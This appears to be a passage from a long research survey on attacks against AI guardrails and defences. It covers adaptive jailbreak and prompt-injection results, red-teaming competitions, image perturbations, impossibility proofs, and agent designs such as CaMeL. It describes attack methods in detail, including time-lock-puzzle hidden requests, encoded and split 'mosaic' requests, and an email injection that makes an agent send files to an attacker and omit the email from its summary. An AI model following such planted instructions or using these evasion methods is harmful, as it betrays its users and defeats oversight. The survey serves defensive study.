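In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

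Some of the defences add reminders to the prompt about which text the model should follow, and some train the model on known attacks. Others screen text with a separate detector or run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. The attacks all followed the same loop: propose a text, score the system's response, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. An algorithm ran this loop in some tests, and people ran it in others.

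Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI assistant comes across planted instructions while using tools such as email and a calendar. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with an automated search that had up to 800 tries per scenario. The two base models are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
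|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have judged the undefended model perfectly robust. The adaptive attack succeeded against it in three quarters of the scenarios. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

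GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack, and some defences seem to have helped it further. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would also achieve a high success rate against it. This is plausible, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

Training models on known attacks was no more effective. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under the adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

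In general, these defences failed because they learned to stop particular attacks, and an attacker can switch to others. Adversarial training gives image classifiers real robustness because the trainer computes new worst-case attacks throughout training. The language-model defences relied on attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. Detectors are also neural networks, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the detector and the model it protects. If a planted instruction looks like an ordinary message, a detector can catch it only by also flagging many harmless messages.

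More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes to attack some of the same systems. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

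Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the attack most likely to beat each defence. Their results show that these defences can be broken but do not measure how much protection they give against a casual attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attempts. They also left out systems that finalise the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions are certain to fail against such systems in most of the scenarios. These systems are an important exception, although they work only for some tasks.

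### What hundreds of thousands of attempts found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. When participants tried to extract confidential information, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded almost four times as often as direct requests.

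The organisers also used a subset of the competition's attacks to measure how the success rate depends on the number of queries. With one query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many queries were allowed. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

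A later competition tested only indirect prompt injections, against agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

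These are rates per attempt, and attacks succeeded against every model. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and a rate of 0.5% would still have meant about 100 successful attacks. But a seventeenfold difference between two leading models suggests that developers can do a lot to make attacks harder. The cause of the difference is unclear, because the models differ in age and general ability as well as in their safety training. Participants also differ greatly in skill, so a low average success rate may partly reflect many poor attempts.

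### Small changes to pictures still work

Many language models now accept pictures, so the original problem of small perturbations returns. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on commercial models were described earlier, had no access to those models' internals. They altered each picture until several public image models represented it much like a different picture or phrase, and relied on the attack transferring to the commercial models. They usually used an L∞ limit of 8/255, as in the CIFAR-10 tests.

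In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that public models would represent them similarly to the words "fake news". They then asked six commercial models, five times per picture, whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, Grok 4.2 97.5%, and a Gemini image model 100%.

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Using photographs of ten celebrities, the team made 90 altered pictures, each meant to make a model identify the person as one of the other nine. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the attacker's choice in only 22% to 54%. The team left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people in photographs.

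Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't help here, because the model misreads the picture and then answers according to that reading. Searching for the picture online doesn't reliably help either, since some altered pictures also misled image search on Google and other search engines.

The attacks have limits. Models read text well, so attacks on pictures with prominent writing, such as medicine boxes, needed a larger budget of 32/255. Even the smaller changes can leave faint traces that an attentive user might notice in a large picture. A long answer can also reveal the attack, for example by naming a product that isn't in the picture.

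### A superhuman player with a blind spot

These systems may not become more robust as they become more capable. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues described robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that a system can improve on ordinary inputs without becoming any more robust. The board game Go is a good test of this, because its best programs have been far stronger than people for years.

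Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, and KataGo misjudged how safe the ring was and did not defend it until too late. Human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The trained opponent also beat other Go programs that it had never trained against.

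Such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go. An attacker can make only legal moves, the goal is clear, and people can teach a beginner how to defend against the ring attack. A robust player is also possible in principle, because a finite game of this kind has a best strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made ring positions to a small fraction of its training games. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. They also built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the old design was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

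| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The attacker with the 91% win rate got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, a trick unrelated to rings. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The other attackers in the table all found variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a person and are equally easy to handle, but what KataGo had learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next.

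The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo won well over 90% of games against the attackers it had already met, if it could search a little. More search also helped against some new attackers. The attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions won only 4% when it searched 4,096. But another attacker still won 42% against the same program at 65,536 positions, so search alone did not remove the weakness.

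Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over nine rounds, they used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train against them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help to build that collection. They also suggest untested methods, such as training against a population of different players. Their results show that a system can be very skilled at a task without being robust, but they cover only three remedies, and some of the untested ones might work.

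### Does size help?

Making a language model larger without training it against attacks doesn't reliably make it more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports this result for several model families on classification tasks such as spam detection. It also reports that attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computing power.

Adversarial training only partly changed this. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn from, but more computing overall. At every model size tested, attackers could keep up by increasing their computing by a smaller factor than defenders did. But the balance shifted toward defenders as models grew, and the paper suggests, by extrapolating beyond the sizes tested, that defenders might have the advantage in the long run.

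*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how often attacks succeed separately from how much computing they take. In its tests, success rates were similar across model sizes, but breaking the larger models took about 20 times as much computing as breaking the smaller ones with GCG, and 2.8 times as much with another attack method.

Making image classifiers larger improves their robustness when trainers also use adversarial training. The 2024 AdvXL project trained a network with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network has a robust accuracy of 71% on ImageNet against attacks that change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, over 10 points above earlier work. Language-model trainers can't copy this method directly, because they have no comparable set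 of permitted changes to train against.

### More time to think

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested another use of computing power. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the team let two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer. The team did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

Many of the tasks had clear right answers. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything to try to make the model answer 42. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. Longer reasoning generally reduced the attacker's success rate, in many cases almost to zero. It also helped when attackers had access to the model's internals, although sufficiently powerful attacks of this kind still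 worked.

Longer reasoning helped much less with requests that might or might not break the rules. An automated attacker with up to 25 attempts soon found wording that got relevant information out of the model, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. Once the attacker removes any sign of bad intent, the rules may allow the model to answer, even though the automated judge counts the answer as harmful. This explanation is reasonable for some cases, but it means that better reasoning can't make up for a rule that doesn't specify what the model should do.

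Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. These averages are rough because each level had only 20 successful prompts, but the overall increase is believable. Roughly doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is a useful gain, though far from the near-zero success rates on the arithmetic tasks.

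Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models. They set the length of each model's reasoning by cutting it off or making it continue. As this length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The prompts told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, and the tests used fixed sets of attacks, so the gain might be smaller against an attacker who adapts.

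Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can do damage if attackers can read it. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, such as a password. Over $L$ tokens, the chance of at least one leak is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. Mentioning the instruction isn't always a security failure, because the model may then ignore it, but a leaked password does harm wherever it appears. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely, since some models use tools while they reason and can take a harmful action before answering.

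The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, however, showed no consistent benefit from reasoning. In five scenarios without a defence, participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with the model's extended reasoning turned on and with it turned off. Their success rate was lower with reasoning in two scenarios and higher in three, including one where it rose from 2.9% to 12.8%. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose how much effort to put into each attack.

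*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. It hypothesises that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If this holds generally, longer reasoning will help the most vulnerable models least, and developers will still have to train models against attacks to benefit from it.

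## Do the proofs about guardrails show that they must fail?

The proofs do not show that every guardrail must fail. A guardrail that refuses every request never lets a harmful output through, so a valid proof of failure needs a further assumption, usually that the guardrail allows harmless requests. The most publicized proof has a gap at this point. Other proofs are sound but rule out only a narrower kind of guardrail, such as one that blocks everything harmful, allows everything harmless and runs quickly.

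### A theorem borrowed from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to extend this result to guardrails. When NIST announced the paper in June 2026, it quoted him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated the claim, for instance in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

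The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem, which is about the length of computer programs. A very short program can output a million copies of the letter "a", but a program that outputs a million random letters generally has to contain them in some form, so it is long.

Vassilev imagines a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. For an unacceptable prompt $x$ and a number $n$, the statement is

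$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to one gives another. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So $T$ is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, from short to long, until the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some prompt. The program then outputs that prompt.
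3. The number $n$ appears only once in this program and takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If everything else, including the checker, takes a million bits, then for $n = 2{,}000{,}000$ the whole program has about 1,000,021 bits, far fewer than $n$.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, $T$ would be false for that prompt, because a program shorter than $n$ bits had just output it. But the checker accepts only true statements. So the program never outputs anything, which means that the checker never accepts a proof of $T$ for any unacceptable prompt.

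So $T$ is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts, and the checker cannot verify it for any of them.

### What a guardrail needs to know

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, so the objections here have no published source. Readers can check them against the four steps above.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because $T$ is about how short a program that outputs the prompt can be. A guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is unacceptable, and the proof doesn't show that any statement of that sort is unprovable.

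Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", and a filter searches for the word. The policy covers infinitely many prompts, and for large $n$ the checker can't prove $T$ for any of them, but the filter still blocks them all. So does a guardrail that refuses everything. The four steps therefore don't show that guardrails must miss something, because the same steps apply to these two guardrails, which miss nothing.

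The proof also assumes the existence of what it is supposed to rule out, a perfect filter for the policy. In step 2 as Vassilev writes it, the program goes through all the unacceptable prompts of each length and no others, so it must have a way to pick them out. Any such method would be a perfect filter. Searching through all texts instead repairs the step, but then the argument applies equally to harmless texts, and $T$ has nothing to do with harm.

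Real models accept only prompts of limited length, and Vassilev gives a separate theorem for them, with two cases. In one case, programs of $n$ bits or fewer can together output every unacceptable prompt. $T$ is then false for all of these prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts a proof of $T$. But the theorem was supposed to provide a true statement that the checker can't verify, and here the checker only rejects false ones, as it should.

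In the other case, some unacceptable prompt needs a program longer than $n$ bits, and Vassilev repeats the search argument, which works once $n$ is large enough. But a limit on prompt length also limits $n$, because a program can always output a prompt by containing it word for word. Once $n$ is a little larger than the longest possible prompt, $T$ is false for every prompt. At Vassilev's figure of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits. The search program, including the checker, has to be shorter than roughly that. A small proof checker would fit, but a language-model checker with a billion 16-bit parameters would be 500 times too large.

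The finite number of prompts is another, simpler reason why no logical obstacle exists here, since a list could in principle give the right verdict on each one. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to check every prompt that fits in a modern context window, but this is a practical limit and doesn't depend on Gödel.

Vassilev's paper contains a better argument, about ambiguity. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. A filter given only these words must either help the thief or refuse the historian. The broader conclusion that attackers can get past today's guardrails is very probably true too, but the evidence for it comes from the adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

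### Policies that no algorithm can apply

For some policies, a perfect guardrail is logically impossible. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They proved that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given output violates it.

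The word filter's policy is decidable, but policies about what a program will do when it runs are often undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. Running it for a million steps without a violation doesn't show that it is safe. In general, a gatekeeper can confirm a violation by watching it happen, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

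Amer and colleagues proved that if a policy is undecidable, every guard gets infinitely many outputs wrong. If a guard got only finitely many wrong, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard can still block every forbidden output, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones, a trade-off that Vassilev's conclusion leaves out.

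*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar theorem about dangerous programs, and adds that no finite blacklist can list them all, because there are infinitely many. This is the closest result to the claim about finite sets of guardrails, but a single general rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the word filter does.

In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used Rice's theorem, a result on undecidable properties of programs, to argue that no filter can reliably judge programs by their behaviour. They granted that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, but pointed out that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

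The theorem sets no minimum rate for such errors, as Amer and colleagues stress, and even infinitely many errors can be rare among the outputs that people request. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the trouble came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. This is only mildly reassuring, since attackers do build such programs. A time limit makes every policy in Pérez-Acle's setting decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run for almost the whole limit on at least one program, which is about as much work as running the program itself.

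But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. Often it only needs to admit the programs it must admit and refuse the ones it must refuse, and it can do either with the rest. Pérez-Acle characterises when a checkable rulebook can do this.

### The defense trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a rewriting step cannot have all of these properties:

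- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts stay exactly as they are.
- Completeness: after the rewriting, every prompt leads to a safe output.

Suppose that prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, that each prompt's harmfulness score equals its position, and that scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. These get ever closer to 0.5, and a continuous defence can't jump there, so it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

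In the general proof, let $f(x)$ be the score of prompt $x$, τ the threshold score below which a prompt is safe, and $D$ the defence. The score also varies continuously with the prompt. The space of prompts must be connected, meaning in one piece, and must contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

1. $D$ leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because $D$ is continuous, it also leaves unchanged any prompt that safe prompts approach arbitrarily closely.
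2. At least one prompt $z$ of this kind is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece, cut off from the others.
3. The score of $z$ can't be above τ, since safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it, and it can't be below τ, since $z$ isn't safe. So $f(z) = \tau$.
4. $D$ leaves $z$ unchanged, so $f(D(z)) = \tau$, whereas completeness requires a score below τ.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the derivation is very probably right. But the failure that it guarantees may be a single prompt exactly at the threshold. If an output with that score is harmless, as they acknowledge, the theorem is true and does no damage. In the example, one could simply count 0.5 as safe and move everything above it down to 0.5. (This way out isn't always available. If the unsafe prompts form a disc surrounded by a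 ring of safe ones, no continuous defence can move the whole disc onto the ring and leave the ring as it is.)

A further theorem gives conditions under which a whole region stays unsafe. Suppose that $D$ never moves two prompts more than $K$ times as far apart as they were. Since $z$ stays put, a prompt at distance $d$ from $z$ moves by at most $(K+1)d$. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance that $D$ moves a prompt, then $D$ can lower the score by at most $\ell(K+1)d$. Any prompt with

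$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)\,d$$

therefore stays unsafe. Whether any such prompts exist depends on the model and the defence. If ℓ equals the steepest slope of the score anywhere, there are none.

The team tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, using a map that sorted prompts by how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how much they appealed to authority. For one smooth defence, the theorem predicted that 3 of the map's 82 cells would stay unsafe. All 3 did, and so did 65 others. But this defence moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer, which no sensible designer would choose. Another defence, which could make prompts jump up to eight cells, left no cell unsafe, but the theorem did not apply to it because it was not continuous.

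Continuity is the assumption that real guardrails most obviously break, because a refusal is an abrupt change in the prompt or output. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. In the example with the line, a defence that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0 is complete and preserves utility. Text isn't continuous either, so they fit a continuous score through the measured prompts, but the troublesome prompt $z$ may then lie between real texts, where no attacker can type it.

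Another theorem covers finite sets of prompts and doesn't require continuity. It implies that a complete defence that preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A defence can do this without failing, since a filter can work by replacing every harmful prompt with the same harmless one.

Bhatt and colleagues list what their results do not cover:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture
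- hard blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defences, and human review
- systems that adapt their threshold
- systems that may reject or redirect a prompt

Many guardrails that companies use are on this list. The trilemma is a good reason not to rely on smooth rewriting alone, but it isn't a general limit on guardrails.

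### Messages that a fast filter cannot read

A filter can be possible in principle and still take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that use much less computation than the model they protect, as filters usually do. They proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

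A time-lock puzzle is quick to set and slow to solve. The standard one asks for the remainder of

$$r^{2^t}$$

after division by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square $r$, take the remainder, square that, and so on $t$ times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. Whoever chose the primes $p$ and $q$ has a shortcut and can replace the exponent $2^t$ by its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

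With the primes 3 and 11, for example, $n$ is 33 and $(p-1)(q-1)$ is 20. For $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver has to square ten times. The setter divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes the answer, $2^4 = 16$. With large primes and a $t$ of a billion, the setter needs a few thousand multiplications, while everybody else needs a billion.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request:

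1. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker runs it with these bits in place of the random choices, which gives an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
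4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. To the filter, the prompt looks exactly like an innocent one.

A filter could reject all such prompts, but the theorem requires it to accept innocent ones nearly always.

This model is strange, since it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that it may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts, in which thieves used a flaw once thought theoretical to steal more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but the theorem only shows that no method of building fast filters works for every model, not that any model in use has prompts like these.

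Two related theorems cover much slower filters, which can use any amount of computing that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But these theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, as a model deliberately trained with a backdoor might. In one theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof needs secure public-key encryption. Most cryptographers believe that both assumptions hold.

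A filter can still check the model's answer. Once the model has decoded a request for bomb instructions, it replies in plain text, and an output filter that recognises bomb instructions can block the reply. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters therefore concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They construct a case in which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model, and only the real-world consequences reveal the harm. The case matters less for bomb instructions, because a user must be able to decode the instructions to follow them.

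Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters that have no access to the model's internals. The proofs don't rule out relying on a model that uses its own judgement after decoding a request, or on a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt the second option makes sense, because anyone who had such a filter and could trust it might as well use it in place of the model.

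### Harmful requests in harmless parts

A user may be able to get past an output filter by asking for the answer in code. In an example from Glukhov and colleagues, shifting each letter by three places turns "allanimalsareequal" into "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo". They assume that the model can apply any reversible code and that an encoded harmful text is still harmful if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, for any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. Any permitted text could therefore be a forbidden one in code, so a filter without the user's code must forbid everything or nothing.

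Unlike the proof from Rice's theorem, this one works for outputs of limited length, but it allows codes that would be useless to an attacker. A code that turns a bomb recipe into "hello" has to contain the recipe, so a user who can decode "hello" already has it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would use a general method such as encryption, which works without knowing the output in advance. A filter could refuse the gibberish that ordinary encryption produces, though this would inconvenience some programmers and puzzle fans. A stricter filter could allow only outputs from an approved list, but this would make the model much less useful.

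Glukhov and colleagues also argue that an attacker can split a forbidden request into parts that are each harmless, ask for them in separate conversations and combine the answers. They call these mosaic prompts. This argument doesn't depend on codes or undecidability. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but any good backup program also has a function that encrypts files. To steal passwords, an attacker might combine an email asking someone to install software, a tool that records keystrokes and a tool that sends a file.

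Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let these parts through. This argument assumes the least of those here and is the hardest to answer with a better filter. How much it matters in practice depends on how much the attacker already knows, because they have to work out which parts to request and how to fit them together, although the model may help with that too. If the parts are easy to find elsewhere, the model adds little. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, because a record of all a user's requests can reveal a pattern that no single request does.

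### The results compared

| Result | What it assumes | What it excludes | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev, program length | A checker that accepts only true statements with valid proofs | Proving, for large $n$, that no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs a given prompt | Any guardrail, even a perfect one |
| Amer and colleagues, exact guards | A model that can output any text, and an undecidable policy | Blocking everything forbidden and nothing else | Overcautious guards, rare errors, and exact guards for decidable policies |
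| Pérez-Acle, safe programs | Programs that may run forever | A checkable rulebook that certifies all safe programs and no others | Catching violations as they happen, and refusing some safe programs |
| Bhatt and colleagues, trilemma | A connected space of prompts, and a continuous score and rewriting that leaves safe prompts unchanged | Bringing every prompt strictly below the threshold | Refusals, yes-or-no filters, output filters and safety training |
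| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles, a filter much faster than the model, and a specially built model | A fast filter for every model that also accepts innocent prompts | Filters for particular models, slower filters, output filters and the model's own judgement |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that no efficient test can recognise | An efficient output filter for every kind of harm | Output filters for harm that is easy to recognise |
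| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | A model that can apply any reversible code, which the user may know | Judging the meaning of an output without knowing the code | Approved lists of outputs |
| Glukhov and colleagues, splitting | An attacker who can request the parts separately and assemble them | Safety from judging each answer separately | Access controls, and monitoring across a user's requests |

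## Can a system be secure when the model inside it can be fooled?

A system can be secure against particular harms even if an attacker can fool the model inside it, because ordinary software can block the model's actions. This works only for harms that designers can prevent with rules about actions and data, such as "send no file to an address that came from an email". It doesn't stop the model from repeating a lie that an attacker planted.

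A language model that can't be fooled is not a realistic goal, because language models don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

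Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the new aim in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

### One hostile email

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Summarise today's emails, and send the budget file to Bob at the address he gives in them." One email is from Bob. Another is from an attacker, who claims that Bob has a new address, which is actually the attacker's own. The attacker also tells the assistant to send the payroll file there too and to leave this email out of the summary.

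Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the basic loop of an agent without protection. In this example it runs as follows:

1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads emails and one that sends files.
2. The model asks to read the emails. The software fetches them and adds them to the conversation.
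3. The model chooses its next step from the whole conversation, which now contains the attacker's instructions. If they fool it, it asks to send both files to the attacker.
4. The software sends the files, because the assistant has permission to send files.
5. The model writes a summary that doesn't mention the attacker's email.

OpenAI produced a similar failure in an internal demonstration of its Atlas browser agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent found a planted email while scanning an inbox and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks, but defences of this sort have mostly failed against attackers who adapt.

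### Writing the plan before reading the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, such as `address`, without seeing its contents.

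CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this design. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the example, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = read_emails("today")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
address = quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", emails)
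budget  = get_file("budget")
send_file(budget, to=address)
show_user(summary)
```

The program is complete before the system opens any email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and calls the tools. The attacker's instruction about the payroll file fails even if the quarantined model follows it, because that model can only return text and no line of the program sends the file.

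The budget file is still at risk because the quarantined model may return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then send the file to the attacker without taking any extra steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in the two-model design.

### Where did the address come from?

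To fix the flaw, CaMeL attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value in the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds of label. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "Readers" record who may see it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from which others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allowed" or "denied".

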